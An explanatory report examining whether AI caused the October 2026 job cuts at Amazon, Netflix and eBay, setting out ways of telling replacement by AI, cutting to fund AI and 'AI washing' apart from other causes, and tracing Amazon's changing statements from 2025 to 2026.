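# The October 2026 job cuts at Amazon, Netflix and eBay, and how far they were tied to AI

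## What it means to say that AI caused a job cut

In October 2026 Amazon, Netflix and eBay cut jobs in four rounds. Amazon cut fewer than 1,000 corporate (office) jobs on October 7 and no more than 250 on October 28. Netflix told its staff on October 14 that it would cut about 1,000 jobs. eBay's chief executive wrote to employees on the evening of October 20 about a 9% reduction, roughly 1,100 jobs, and the press reported it by October 21. These figures come from EconoTimes' *October Tech Layoff Plans and Cuts Top 5,000, NDTV Profit Tally Says* (2026). Amazon released no totals, so its two figures come from unnamed people who spoke to Reuters.

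### The three companies

Amazon runs an online shop and a cloud-computing business and sells devices such as the Kindle. It employs about 1.5 million people, most of them in warehouses and delivery. When 2026 began, it was in the middle of a much larger reduction, with 14,000 corporate jobs cut in the autumn of 2025 and another 16,000 in January, according to Oman Observer's *Did AI take your job, or was your employer ‘AI-Washing’?* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times. It was also investing in data centers for AI.

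Netflix had about 16,000 full-time employees at the end of 2025. ABC News reported in *Netflix is laying off 6% of its workforce* (2026) that the company's second-quarter revenue was 13% higher than a year before and its profit 9% higher. Investors were still unhappy. In *Netflix cuts about 6% of jobs in biggest layoff since 2022*, Jayaprakash and Mehraj (2026) reported that its share price had fallen around 25% since January, and described worries about how much time people spend watching and about a failed attempt to buy much of Warner Bros. Discovery.

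eBay runs an online marketplace for new and used goods. It had about 12,300 employees at the end of 2025, before a first round of 800 cuts in February, and its shares had risen nearly 40% in 2026 by the time of the October announcement, according to 信報財經新聞's *eBay精簡並加碼增長領域 擬裁員約9%* (2026). Second-quarter revenue was up 15%, as Morton (2026), in *eBay Cuts 9% Of Workforce In Second Major Round Of Layoffs*, noted. So the plainest explanation of a layoff, that the company is selling less, fits neither eBay nor Netflix in its simple form. That leaves room for AI as an explanation, and for a good many others.

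### Three links between AI and a job cut

"AI caused the cut" can mean at least three things, and people who argue about layoffs often mean different ones.

Most readers take a job cut caused by AI to mean replacement, in which a company cuts a job because an AI system now does the work or lets fewer people do it. In November 2025 Enrique Lores, then chief executive of HP, forecast replacement when he told investors that embedding AI in the company would lead to as many as 6,000 job cuts over the coming years. Peter Cappelli, a professor at the Wharton School, told The New York Times that such forecasts deserve scepticism because the AI that would take over the jobs has not yet arrived. A company that cuts jobs on a forecast may honestly believe it, and AI has then influenced the decision, but AI is not yet doing the work when the people leave. Cuts made on forecasts may be far more common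 than cuts made because of AI in use. Built In's *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it ‘AI Washing’?* cites a survey of more than 1,000 executives in which 60% had cut staff in anticipation of AI and 2% had made large cuts because of AI actually in use.

When a company cuts jobs to fund AI, it uses the payroll savings to pay for chips, data centers or AI engineers, whether or not AI can do the work of the employees it dismissed. Oman Observer reports that most analysts explain Amazon's earlier cuts this way. A company could dismiss the same people to pay for a new headquarters, so cuts of this kind don't show that AI has replaced the employees.

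Reorganising around AI means cutting jobs in some teams and adding them in others because the company wants different skills or products. Pinterest gave this as one reason for cutting about 15% of its staff, saying it was "reallocating resources to AI-focused roles". HubSpot, a maker of marketing software that cut nearly 660 jobs in October 2026, is a clearer example. EconoTimes reported that its chief executive, Yamini Rangan, described a change of strategy involving AI but said efficiency gains from AI did not drive the cuts.

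The reason for a cut affects whether the jobs are likely to return. Jobs that AI has taken over are unlikely to return when budgets grow. Jobs that a company cut to pay for data centers might return once it stops building them. After a reorganisation, the company may keep hiring, but not the people it let go.

### The other usual causes

Companies still cut jobs for reasons that predate AI, and the most familiar in technology is over-hiring. Technology firms have cut more than 700,000 jobs worldwide since 2022, and Oman Observer describes much of that as a correction for hiring too many people during the pandemic. Herald Economy's *아마존·넷플릭스 잇달아 감원…직원 수백명 해고* (2026), published in the same month as the October cuts, quoted Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, on pandemic over-hiring.

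Delayering means removing levels of management between the chief executive and the staff who write code or answer customers. Amazon has said that most of its earlier cuts were meant to reduce bureaucracy, a closely related aim.

Weak sales, or growth that disappoints investors, can also lead to cuts. Reporters and companies may disagree about whether this was the cause. The headline of CBS News' *Netflix is cutting 6% of its workforce as its revenue growth slows* links the cuts to growth, while Netflix's two chief executives told staff that the business was strong and growing. A change of strategy can leave a whole team working on a product the company no longer wants. An acquisition can leave a company with two departments doing the same job.

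A company can also move the work abroad, where someone else does the employee's job. Several of these explanations could apply to eBay in 2026. Some employees who lost their jobs in February said that the work was going overseas, and in July eBay completed its purchase of Depop, a second-hand clothing marketplace. Morton also points to a pressure unrelated to technology. In May, Ryan Cohen, the chief executive of the video-game retailer GameStop, made an unsolicited offer for eBay and called for $2 billion in annual savings. eBay's board refused the offer, and GameStop raised its stake to about 9.8%. eBay has not indicated whether any of this influenced the October cuts.

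### One team, cut from 100 to 80

Suppose a company has a support team of 100 people who together resolve 100,000 customer requests a month, and it cuts the team to 80. The cut looks the same from outside whatever the cause, but each cause would leave different traces.

| Cause | What an investigator would find |
|---|---|
| Replacement by AI | A chatbot settles 20,000 requests a month alone, or software lets each person settle 1,250 instead of 1,000. Waiting times hold steady and the posts stay empty. |
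| Cutting to fund AI | No tool has taken over any requests. Waiting times grow, and spending on AI rises as the payroll falls. |
| Reorganising around AI | The company closes support posts while it opens posts for people who build or check AI products. |
| Earlier over-hiring | The team grew quickly in 2021. Requests later fell back to 80,000, before any chatbot arrived. |
| Delayering | The 20 were supervisors. The same 80 people answer customers as before. |
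| Weak sales | Orders fall by a fifth, and requests fall with them. |
| Change of strategy | The company drops a product that produced 20,000 of the requests. |
| Acquisition | A newly bought firm has support staff of its own, who absorb the work. |
| Moving work abroad | Twenty similar posts open in another country. |

Real cuts are harder to classify than those in the table because they can have several causes. Suppose the chatbot settles 8,000 requests, weaker sales remove 7,000, and the company moves the remaining 5,000 to an office abroad. Replacement by AI then accounts for 8 of the 20 jobs. If the company mentions AI in its announcement, a database of layoffs may well record 20 AI job cuts, which is 12 too many. If the company mentions only "simplifying operations", the same database may record none, which is 8 too few.

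Sometimes even this arithmetic fails, because the causes can't be added together. A finance department might order every team to shrink by a fifth to pay for a data center, and the head of a 100-person support team might choose the 20 posts that the chatbot covers best. The need to fund AI would explain why there was a cut, and the chatbot would explain who lost their jobs. Without the chatbot, 20 other people would have left and customers would have waited longer. If finance had not ordered the cut, the head of support might have kept all 100 people and given them harder cases. There is no good answer to what percentage of this cut AI caused. It is better to ask what would have happened without each cause, though an outsider can rarely answer that with much confidence.

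### AI attribution and AI washing

An AI attribution is a statement by a company, a reporter or a layoff tracker that AI is a reason for a job cut. It does not show that AI replaced anyone. Layoff trackers are databases that add up cuts from company statements, news reports and official notices. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, publishes the best-known American count. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out that this count records the reasons employers give and does not independently measure what drove each cut. Layoffs.fyi, which tracks technology jobs, also accepts press reports that link cuts to AI, so it can label a round of cuts as AI-related even if the company never mentioned AI.

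The AI label is broad as well as second-hand. Employers named AI as the reason for 28% of the job cuts they announced in November 2026, according to *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (Inland News Today, 2026). When Andy Challenger, chief revenue officer of Challenger, Gray & Christmas, explained that month's rise in cuts, he spoke of companies "reorganizing around automation and AI" (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). He said elsewhere that employers were tying AI to long-term plans. Neither description means that AI has already taken over the work.

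Accusing a company of AI washing means accusing it of dishonestly naming AI as the reason for cuts it made for other reasons. The phrase first described firms that claimed to use AI when they did not. Forrester, a market research firm, applied it to layoffs in January 2026. According to Fortune (2026), Forrester's term covers both using AI to justify cuts made for other reasons and cutting too early in the hope of AI savings. It is better to keep these separate, because a manager who cuts 20 support jobs because of an over-optimistic sales pitch for a chatbot has made a mistake but may have told the truth about the reason.

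Companies have an incentive to blame AI for job cuts made for other reasons, a practice known as AI washing. Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, called AI a "very investor-friendly message" compared with admitting that business is poor. In a survey of 1,000 US hiring managers reported by The Daily Upside, 59% said they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it is received better than financial trouble. AI washing is harder to establish than the fact that AI did not replace workers, because it depends on managers' actual reasons. A company that cuts jobs to fund AI and says so is not AI washing.

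### Five tests

Judging whether AI caused a job cut starts with the company's exact words and whom it was addressing. Statements to investors deserve more weight than a spokesperson's comments to a reporter, because false ones carry a legal risk. David Shargel of the law firm Bracewell (2026) warned that companies "can face serious repercussions" if regulators think they have misled shareholders. But much of what companies say about layoffs is too vague to be false. In a statement carried by Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cuts more jobs, in devices unit, after flurry of product rollouts* (2026), Amazon said its October 28 cuts would help it "operate more efficiently", a phrase that would fit nearly every row of the table above.

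If AI replaced people, the job losses should fall where AI is useful, such as in customer support and programming. Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon confirms job cuts impacting hundreds of employees in retail unit* that Amazon's October 7 round hit both customer service and retail engineering teams. Forrester's analyst Gownder told The Daily Upside that software development is less open to AI washing than other work, because AI really is changing it quickly. That makes replacement plausible in a software team but doesn't show that it happened, since programmers also lose their jobs when a company cancels a product.

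The best public evidence on which types of jobs were cut is often the WARN notice, the advance notice of a large layoff that US law requires many employers to give. The federal rule generally covers employers with at least 100 workers and calls for 60 days' warning, and notices often list job titles at each site. They don't cover smaller rounds or jobs outside the United States. This limits their use for Amazon's October 7 round, which also affected staff in India and the United Kingdom, according to *Amazon to cut nearly 1,000 white-collar jobs across stores division* (Sinkewicz, 2026).

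A company's hiring after a cut can rule out some explanations. If it soon advertises the same posts in the same city, AI has probably not taken over the work. Advertising the same posts in another country suggests a move abroad, and advertising new posts in AI engineering suggests reorganisation. If the company doesn't hire, the cause is less clear, because that fits replacement by AI, over-hiring and weak sales equally well. eBay did not say in October whether it would relocate or refill any of the posts it was cutting, so this check has to rely on its later job advertisements.

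The most direct test of replacement is whether the company's AI tools do the work that the departing people did. The best evidence would be that a tool was in daily use before the cut, with figures for how much work it completes and how often a person has to step in. Companies seldom publish that. Human Resources Director offers a lower bar that is easier to apply, which is that a plan looks a lot like plain cost-cutting if it doesn't specify the work being redesigned. Employees can also provide evidence. Shargel observed that they tend to know how much their employer uses AI, and the 80 people left on the support team would know whether a chatbot was resolving a fifth of the requests.

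Lastly, a company's accounts show whether sales were falling, what the layoffs cost and how fast AI spending was growing. Much of that spending is capital expenditure, money for lasting assets such as data centers and chips, which a company charges against profit over several years. Suppose the 20 support workers cost $70,000 each a year. Cutting them saves $1.4 million a year, which equals the yearly charge for $7 million of servers spread over five years. Profit stays the same, but in the first year the company spends $7 million in cash and saves only $1.4 million. Accounts can therefore show that a company had a motive to cut jobs for AI and how much the savings could cover, but not whether the money saved on a particular salary was spent on a particular chip. eBay, for instance, said that its savings would support "strategic and operating initiatives", which may or may not include AI.

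### When a company does not mention AI

Netflix's chief executives wrote in October of being "disciplined about where we prioritize our people and resources". eBay spoke of aligning its teams with its priorities. Neither phrase mentions AI, but that does not settle whether AI caused the cuts.

A company's silence about AI is weak evidence of whether AI played a part in its job cuts. A company whose chatbot has taken over support work may prefer not to tell customers or the remaining staff. One that is cutting jobs to fund data centers may accurately describe the decision as financial discipline. But a company may also leave AI out because AI had nothing to do with the cuts.

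A company's silence about AI is strong evidence that AI played no part in a job cut only if silence is much more common when AI played no part. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI played a part in 50 of 100 cuts, and that companies don't mention AI in 30 of those 50 or in 40 of the other 50. The remaining 10 are cases of AI washing, where companies attribute cuts to AI that it played no part in. AI then played a part in 30 of the 70 cuts where companies were silent, so silence lowers an outsider's estimate from 50% to 43%. A mention of AI is stronger evidence, since AI played a part in 20 of the 30 cuts where companies mentioned it, but one in three mentions is still false.

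A company's explicit denial that AI caused its job cuts is more useful evidence than silence because it makes a specific claim that could be false, but it rules out only the cause it names. HubSpot's chief executive said that efficiency gains from AI were not the driver of the company's cuts, but in the same account described a strategy that AI had helped to change.

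## Amazon's earlier cuts and its changing account of AI, June 2025 to September 2026

In June 2025 Amazon's chief executive forecast that AI would shrink the company's office workforce. Over the next eight months Amazon cut about 30,000 office jobs, and he denied that AI was behind them. Amazon's earlier statements can be used to support almost any explanation of the October 2026 cuts, so their exact wording and dates matter.

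### The June 2025 forecast

On June 17, 2025, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, sent employees a message about generative AI, which Amazon also published. Most of it was about products, including a shopping assistant with tens of millions of users, a rebuilt customer service chatbot, and more than 1,000 AI services and applications that Amazon had built or was building. He expected AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, to let employees spend less time on "rote work".

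Near the end, Jassy wrote that Amazon would need fewer employees for some of its current jobs and more for other kinds of work. He said the net effect was hard to predict, but he expected efficiency gains from AI to reduce the total corporate workforce "in the next few years".

Jassy was forecasting that AI would replace workers, since fewer people would do the same work with its help. The forecast is vague, because he gave no number and named no team, and "the next few years" could easily run to 2028. It also concerns only total headcount. If Amazon dismissed 10,000 support staff and hired 10,000 engineers, the forecast would be wrong even if AI had replaced many of the support staff.

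In the same message, Jassy wrote of running Amazon like "the world's largest start-up", with lean, fast-moving teams, and called AI "a substantial catalyst" for this. So he had tied AI to the size and speed of teams four months before the first big cut.

Jassy sounded more reassuring on the July 31 earnings call, where he promised that AI would make employees' jobs "more enjoyable". Lichtenberg (2025), in *Andy Jassy says Amazon has chosen to 'embrace' AI*, heard a different tone in this, but at most the emphasis had changed. Jassy had already told staff in June that agents would make their jobs "more exciting and fun", and in July he still expected AI to change "very substantially the way we work".

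### The 14,000 cuts of October 2025

In late October 2025, Reuters reported that Amazon was about to cut as many as 30,000 corporate jobs. The news agency's unnamed sources said the company wanted to streamline operations and make up for over-hiring during the pandemic, according to Marketing-Interactive's *Amazon reportedly plans to cut up to 30,000 corporate jobs*. On October 28, Amazon announced about 14,000 job cuts.

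Beth Galetti, who runs human resources at Amazon, told staff in a message Amazon published the same day that the company was "further reducing bureaucracy, removing layers, and shifting resources" towards its biggest bets. She mentioned AI only when explaining why a company that was doing well would cut jobs, a question she expected employees to ask. She wrote that the world was changing quickly and that AI was "enabling companies to innovate much faster than ever before", so Amazon needed fewer layers and more "ownership", its word for letting the people who do the work make the decisions.

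Axios' *Amazon will cut 14,000 corporate roles, nods to AI-driven changes* (2025) treated this as an AI attribution, and in a broad sense it was. But in Galetti's argument AI raises the pace of competition, and Amazon's layers of management keep it from matching that pace. She did not write that AI was doing the work of the 14,000 people, or soon would. (Axios also quoted her as "convicted" that Amazon should be leaner, where Amazon's post has "convinced". Nothing turns on it.)

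Two days later, on the quarterly earnings call, Mark Mahaney of the investment bank Evercore ISI asked Jassy whether AI was making Amazon efficient enough to hold its headcount roughly flat. According to the transcript from Amazon (2025), Jassy replied that the cuts were "not really financially driven" and "not even really AI-driven, not right now, at least", and said the reason was culture.

Jassy used "culture" to mean roughly what other companies call delayering. He said that a company that grows fast for several years ends up with many more people and layers. The layers, he said, weaken ownership among front-line staff, who ought to make easily reversed decisions themselves, and slow the company down. The transcript doesn't support Fortune's (2025) interpretation that the dismissed employees were a poor cultural fit.

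There is some reason to believe the denial, because Jassy was speaking to investors, who tend to like the AI explanation, and he didn't give it when Mahaney's question gave him the chance. But he also had a motive to play AI down. His June forecast had alarmed many people, and repeating it in the week of 14,000 dismissals would have alarmed more. The denial was also narrow. Jassy ended the same answer by saying that the "technology transformation happening right now" made it especially important to be lean and flat, as Galetti had argued.

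### The hiring that came before

Amazon cited excess growth before it made forecasts about AI. In March 2023 Jassy told staff that Amazon would eliminate about 9,000 more positions, saying that most of its businesses had added "a significant amount of headcount" over several years. These were part of a reduction of at least 27,000 corporate jobs between late 2022 and 2023, which Fortune (2025) put at a high-single-digit percentage of Amazon's office jobs. ChatGPT was only a few months old in March 2023, so Amazon can hardly have replaced 27,000 office workers with generative AI by then. Amazon has therefore shown that it will make cuts on this scale for other reasons.

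It is harder to say how many surplus office workers Amazon still had by 2025. Nickelsburg (2026), in *Amazon lays off 16,000 employees in major reduction of force*, reported that Amazon's headcount roughly doubled between 2019 and 2024. That figure includes warehouse and delivery staff, so it doesn't show how many office workers were surplus.

Nickelsburg also interviewed Matt McClain, who joined Amazon in 2020 to help predict how many employees it would need and lost his job in the October 2025 round. He disputed the word "over-hiring." "We actually hired what we needed at the time," he said, and then growth slowed and the company needed fewer people, especially recruiters. McClain attributed the cuts to falling demand for staff, while Jassy's account suggests that the company had let itself become bloated. AI is not the main cause in either account, although McClain added that Amazon expected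 people to be more efficient by using it.

### The 16,000 cuts of January 2026

Galetti announced about 16,000 more cuts on January 28, 2026. Her message, which Amazon (2026) published in full, does not contain the word AI. The closest she came to mentioning it was a reference to "a world that's changing faster than ever". She gave the same reasons as in October 2025, which were to reduce layers, increase ownership and remove bureaucracy. She wrote that some teams had finished reorganising in October, while others had not finished until January.

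Outside reporting supports her account of the timing. Bloomberg's *Amazon Gears Up to Ax Thousands More Corporate Employees* (2026) cited people who said that managers had been free to choose between cutting in October and waiting until the new year. The two announcements also add up to the 30,000 cuts that Reuters had reported before either was made. They look like one programme carried out in two stages, with its approximate size settled by October 2025. If so, the reasons Jassy gave for the cuts on the October call apply to most of the January cuts too.

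Nickelsburg reports that Jassy repeated the denial that month in an interview with The Information at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Jassy said that Amazon was not using AI to replace the workers it had laid off. He blamed pandemic over-hiring for a bureaucracy in which "you've got the pre-meeting for the pre-meeting for the meeting".

Two senior employees gave Nickelsburg a different account on condition of anonymity, saying that managers expected them to use AI to cover the extra work when their teams shrank. Nickelsburg saw screenshots of a dashboard that managers allegedly use to track how often each person uses the AI tools. Both employees expected their usage to count in performance reviews, but an Amazon spokesperson said the company does not use it in evaluations.

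The account of two anonymous employees is weak evidence about a company with hundreds of thousands of office workers, but it and Jassy's can both be true. Amazon may have cut jobs to remove layers and then told the remaining staff to rely on AI. In that case, AI was a cause only if managers would have cut fewer jobs without the tools.

### One office job in twelve

Amazon had roughly 350,000 corporate employees before the October 2025 round. The 14,000 cuts were 4.0% of that number and the 16,000 were 4.6%, for a total of 8.6%. Reuters' figure of "nearly 10%" is somewhat high. The 30,000 jobs were about 2% of Amazon's whole workforce of about 1.55 million.

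Amazon's office workforce may have shrunk by less than 8.6%, which is the share of roles the company said it would cut. The October figure of about 14,000 roles appears to be a net figure, since Galetti described it as "an overall reduction" after allowing for hiring in some areas. In January she wrote only that the cuts would affect about 16,000 roles, while the company kept hiring elsewhere. Amazon also gave most of the affected employees 90 days to look for another job inside the company, and those who found one stayed.

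The total also allows a rough test of the explanation that Amazon was cutting layers of management. In 2024 Jassy asked each major division to raise its ratio of individual contributors (employees who manage nobody) to managers by at least 15% by the end of March 2025, according to Stocktwits' *Amazon Layoffs*. If Amazon had one manager for every six other office employees, its 350,000 corporate staff would have included 50,000 managers and 300,000 others. Raising the ratio by 15%, from 6 to 6.9, would leave about 43,500 managers, a drop of 6,500.

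Amazon's deadline for that target had passed before the October cuts. A second push of the same size would account for little more than a fifth of the 30,000 cuts. That estimate uses an invented ratio of managers to other employees, but even with one manager for every three other employees, the number of managers would fall by about 11,400. Under the first ratio, Amazon would have had to dismiss three out of five managers for all 30,000 cuts to come from management. Fortune reported that the October round mostly affected middle managers, which is possible for 14,000 cuts but much harder to believe for all 30,000.

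So a large share of the people who lost their jobs probably managed nobody. "Reducing bureaucracy" might explain why some of them were cut, such as recruiters with no jobs to fill or staff who coordinated between layers that no longer exist. Others must have been cut for different reasons, which could include AI, dropped projects or a wish to free money for data centers.

### Smaller rounds in 2026

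In her January message, Galetti wrote that announcing broad cuts every few months was "not our plan," though every team would continue to make adjustments. Amazon has made many cuts since, and they continued after September. Sinkewicz and others reported rounds in October, and *Amazon cuts white-collar jobs across Kindle, books and HR units* (Betz, 2026) describes another in December.

At the start of March, Amazon laid off at least 100 office workers in the division that designs its warehouse robots. The company told Reuters that it regularly reviews its organisations so that teams are "best set up to innovate" (Bensinger, 2026, *Amazon cuts more jobs; this time in robotics unit*). *Amazon cuts jobs in robotics division amid cost reductions* (Vimal, 2026) described the cuts as part of a drive to lower costs that had removed more than 57,000 corporate roles since late 2022. That is a reporter's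 interpretation, and it fits poorly with Jassy's claim that money was not really the motive. In May, Amazon confirmed that it had cut a "small number" of jobs in the team that serves independent sellers, Outlook Business reported.

Amazon was recruiting at the same time. Hale (2026), *They come in with an energy and excitement*, reported in June that Amazon would take on 11,000 interns and junior staff during the year. Interns are temporary, so this hiring doesn't offset 11,000 of the cuts. But if AI were already doing most beginners' work at Amazon, the company would have little reason to hire so many of them.

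On July 22, Amazon confirmed cuts in its artificial general intelligence (AGI) unit. AGI is a hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a person's, but the unit's actual work is developing Amazon's own large AI models, so some of the people who lost their jobs were building AI. Tilo (2026), in *Amazon lays off staff in artificial general intelligence unit*, noted posts by dismissed employees who had worked on customising models and on post-training, which turns a raw model into a usable product. Amazon did not disclose how many people it dismissed.

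A spokesperson told Millward (2026), in *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report*, that building large models remained "one of the most important things we're working on" and that the company was "sharpening our focus". The circumstances fit this account fairly well. The AGI unit's head had left in late 2025, and Amazon had moved the unit's work under Peter DeSantis, who ran chips and quantum computing. 茄子 (2026), in *亚马逊AGI团队被曝裁员*, wrote that DeSantis had admitted in June that Amazon's models were not yet at the frontier for the largest and most demanding tasks. Tilo found more than 100 open jobs in the unit at the time of the cuts.

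The executive took over a team that was behind its rivals, dropped some of its work and kept hiring for the rest, which is a reorganisation around AI. Nobody at Amazon suggested that AI had taken over post-training. The advertised vacancies are also evidence that AI did not replace the staff, although they would be stronger evidence if they were clearly for the same kind of work.

### Whether the statements contradict each other

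| Date and speaker | On AI | On layers and speed | Position on replacement by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025, Jassy to staff | Efficiency gains will reduce the corporate workforce "in the next few years" | Amazon should be lean and fast | Predicts it |
| October 28, 2025, Galetti to staff | AI lets companies innovate faster | Fewer layers, more ownership | Takes none |
| October 30, 2025, Jassy to investors | "Not even really AI-driven, not right now, at least" | Fast growth added layers and slowed the company | Denies it for these cuts |
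| January 2026, Jassy at Davos | Amazon is not replacing laid-off workers with AI | Over-hiring led to bureaucracy | Denies it |
| January 28, 2026, Galetti to staff | No mention | Fewer layers, more ownership, less bureaucracy | Takes none |
| July 2026, spokesperson on the AGI unit | Building large models remains a priority | A sharper focus will let Amazon move faster | Takes none |

In June 2025 Jassy forecast that AI would shrink Amazon's workforce over the next few years. In October he denied that AI had caused one set of cuts, but he added "not right now, at least", which did not rule out later cuts from AI. Headlines that present the October remark as a reversal are wrong, because AI could shrink a workforce by 2028 without having caused a layoff in 2025.

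The two October statements are harder to reconcile, because Galetti and Jassy were explaining the same cuts in the same week. If "AI-driven" means that AI now does the work, they agree, since neither claimed that. But Jassy's denial goes too far if the term means that AI was among the reasons for the decision. Galetti had named AI when she explained why a healthy company needed to cut jobs, and Jassy himself cited the technological upheaval a few sentences after his denial. The most natural reading is that Amazon's leaders saw AI as a reason to hurry, but not yet as a substitute for the people they were dismissing. This ties the cuts to AI only weakly, since a company can say the same about any reorganisation it was already planning.

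One phrase in Galetti's October 2025 message makes the two periods harder to separate. Referring to what Jassy had said earlier in the year, she wrote that she expected Amazon to find more places in 2026 to remove layers and "realize efficiency gains". When Jassy used those words in June, he meant gains from AI. Galetti may have been hinting to staff that his forecast would start to come true in 2026. Her January 2026 message has no such phrase. If managers had already planned the January cuts in October, as Bloomberg's sources suggest, the AI gains she had in mind would apply mainly to later rounds.

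The statements are consistent partly because they are so vague. Jassy could claim to have been right if AI replaces a large share of Amazon's office staff by 2028, and also if most of the cuts turn out to have been about managers and meetings. None of the statements specifies how many jobs AI tools had made unnecessary in any team.

Jassy's denial also became less relevant with time, because "right now" meant October 2025. On August 25, 2026, Galetti (2026), a former programmer, described in *I'm an Amazon SVP who hadn't coded in 25 years* how she had written 100,000 lines of code with AI. She presented this as a story about what employees can now build, and lines of code are a poor measure of useful work. But a head of human resources who can produce software without a programmer is an example of Jassy's forecast that fewer people would do some of today's jobs. By the end of September 2026,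 his denial was eleven months old, and more than a year of his "next few years" had passed.

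## Amazon's cuts of October 7 and October 28

Almost a year after Jassy told investors that AI was not behind Amazon's cuts, the company cut office jobs twice in one month. It did not mention AI in the reason it gave for either round. But both rounds reportedly hit teams whose work AI tools can partly do, such as programming and customer service, so Amazon's stated reasons are weak evidence about whether AI played a part.

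Both rounds were small. Fewer than 1,250 people lost their jobs in total, or about 0.4% of Amazon's office staff if the 30,000 earlier cuts had brought that staff down to 320,000. If 5% of those employees resigned in a year, which is an invented and rather low rate, about 1,300 would leave in an average month, and Amazon could shrink by more than it did through October's layoffs just by not replacing them. AI might therefore be reducing the number of office workers Amazon needs without affecting its layoffs. Layoffs this small also raise the question of why Amazon cut these particular jobs when it did, which a general belief that AI makes people more efficient doesn't answer.

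### October 7: the Stores division

On Wednesday, October 7, Amazon confirmed that it had cut jobs, mostly in Stores, the division that runs its main shopping site. That day was the second and last of Prime Big Deal Days, a sale for members of its paid Prime programme. Business Insider reported the cuts first, according to Reuters' *Amazon Makes Fresh Job Cuts, Mainly in Retail Division* (2026). Amazon supplied only some of the details in the press reports.

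| What the press reported | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Amazon cut a small number of jobs, mainly in Stores | Amazon's own confirmation |
| Fewer than 1,000 office workers lost their jobs | An unnamed person who spoke to Reuters |
| The cuts reached customer service and the teams that support independent sellers | Posts in Amazon's internal chat channels, which affected employees shared with Reuters |
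| The cuts also reached retail engineering | Bishop, who listed the other two teams as well |
| Employees in the US, India and the UK lost their jobs | Reuters and Sinkewicz |

The figure "fewer than 1,000" is an upper limit, but other reports soon treated 1,000 as an estimate. Sinkewicz's headline used "nearly 1,000", and by the end of the month Reuters itself was using "about 1,000". KIRO 7's *Amazon layoffs hit hundreds in retail; Seattle impact unclear* (2026) and Bishop both used "hundreds", which is safer. If Amazon cut 400 jobs, for example, "about 1,000" would be more than double the true number.

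In a one-sentence explanation sent by email, an Amazon spokesperson wrote that the company had "adjusted parts of our Stores business" because it believed "this structure will better enable us to deliver on our priorities." The spokesperson did not mention AI, costs, falling demand or layers of management, although Galetti had written at length about layers when she announced the larger rounds. Amazon, which has a $220 billion spending plan, may well count AI among its priorities, but the spokesperson did not name any.

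The list of affected teams fits replacement by AI better, since it includes customer service and engineering, but team names can mislead. Reuters' source described the people who lost their jobs as white-collar workers, and those in customer service may not have answered customers. They might have forecast how many agents Amazon needs in December, written the refund rules or managed a supplier of call-center staff. A chatbot that settles complaints can replace an agent directly, but it would replace a forecaster only if Amazon ended up with so few agents that there was less forecasting to do.

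The date also provides weak evidence about which jobs were cut. Amazon would be unlikely to dismiss the people who answer customers during one of its biggest sales, so the jobs probably involved less direct contact with customers.

### October 28: devices and services

Three weeks later, early on Wednesday, October 28, Amazon texted and emailed staff in its devices and services unit about another round of cuts. The unit develops Kindle e-readers, Alexa voice assistant devices and other consumer electronics, according to IANS's *Amazon lays off nearly 250 employees from devices and services division* (2026). When Reuters asked, Amazon confirmed the cuts but said only that it was eliminating "a small number of roles". A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the round covered no more than 250 jobs, mainly in software development.

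Reuters also saw one of the emails, sent by Cherie Robinson, a human resources vice president in the unit. In the report carried by Tuoi Tre News, she attributed the cuts to "a thorough review of our structure". The quoted phrase doesn't mention AI or specify what the reviewers were looking for. They might have counted managers, compared each team with the products it was due to build, or asked how much code AI was now writing.

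The spokesperson gave a slightly more specific reason than Amazon had for the October 7 cuts. The new cuts would help Amazon operate more efficiently and "better align with our product roadmap", the plan of what the unit will build and when. Amazon didn't mention AI this time either. Taken at face value, the roadmap reason is a change of strategy, with Amazon keeping the programmers it needs for its next products and dismissing others.

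The timing of the cuts fits that reading fairly well. Quasim (2026), in *Amazon cuts 250 jobs in devices unit*, noted that they followed several weeks of launches. Amazon had shown new Kindles around October 1 and new tablets around October 8, and on the day of the layoffs it announced an alarm clock and a photo frame that run Alexa. Much of the software for a new device has to be ready by the time it goes on sale. If the next generation of devices needs less new code, or different code, some of the people who wrote software for the last generation have no project to move to.

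A change in the tablets' operating system could have reduced the need for software staff for reasons unrelated to AI. Quasim's outlet had described the devices as Android tablets, while Amazon's older Fire tablets ran Fire OS, a variant of Android that Amazon maintained itself. A company that gives up its own operating system needs fewer people to maintain it. However, nobody has reported this as the reason for the cuts, and Amazon did not specify which products they would affect.

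AI could also have affected the cuts through the roadmap. The new tablets come with Alexa+, the generative AI version of the assistant. If Amazon was dismissing people who had worked on the old Alexa and hiring others who knew how to build on large language models, the round would count as reorganising around AI, even though AI had not taken over anyone's work. New job advertisements for Alexa+ developers would support this reading.

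Weak company-wide sales are a poor explanation for the cuts. Amazon's net sales in the second quarter of 2026 were $200.6 billion, 20% more than a year earlier, and its operating income rose from $19.2 billion to $27.5 billion. But those totals include its fast-growing cloud business, so they provide almost no information about Kindle sales.

### What AI already does in these jobs

If AI replaced any of these employees, Amazon must have had tools that could do their work. It certainly had some, though they are better documented for programming than for the other functions.

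Jassy's message of June 2025 mentioned a customer service chatbot that Amazon had rebuilt with generative AI. He did not give the most important figure, the share of requests it settles without a person. Amazon has also offered independent sellers an AI assistant since 2024. A seller who asks it why a listing has disappeared may no longer need to contact the support team. The assistant could therefore replace some seller support staff, but it is unknown how many questions it now handles in their place.

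The available figures for programming are old. TechSpot's *Amazon engineers say AI has turned coding into an assembly line* reported Jassy's claim that Amazon Q, an AI assistant, had cut the average time needed to upgrade an application from 50 developer-days to a few hours, saving 4,500 developer-years in total. At 250 working days a year, that is 1,125,000 days, or 22,500 upgrades at 50 days each.

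Saving this much work doesn't mean Amazon could do without 4,500 programmers. A team upgrades an application once and then leaves it alone until the next version of the underlying software, so the saving is largely a one-off, while salaries recur every year. Teams might also have postponed many of those upgrades if each one had really taken 50 days. In that case the tool did extra work rather than reducing the number of programmers Amazon needed.

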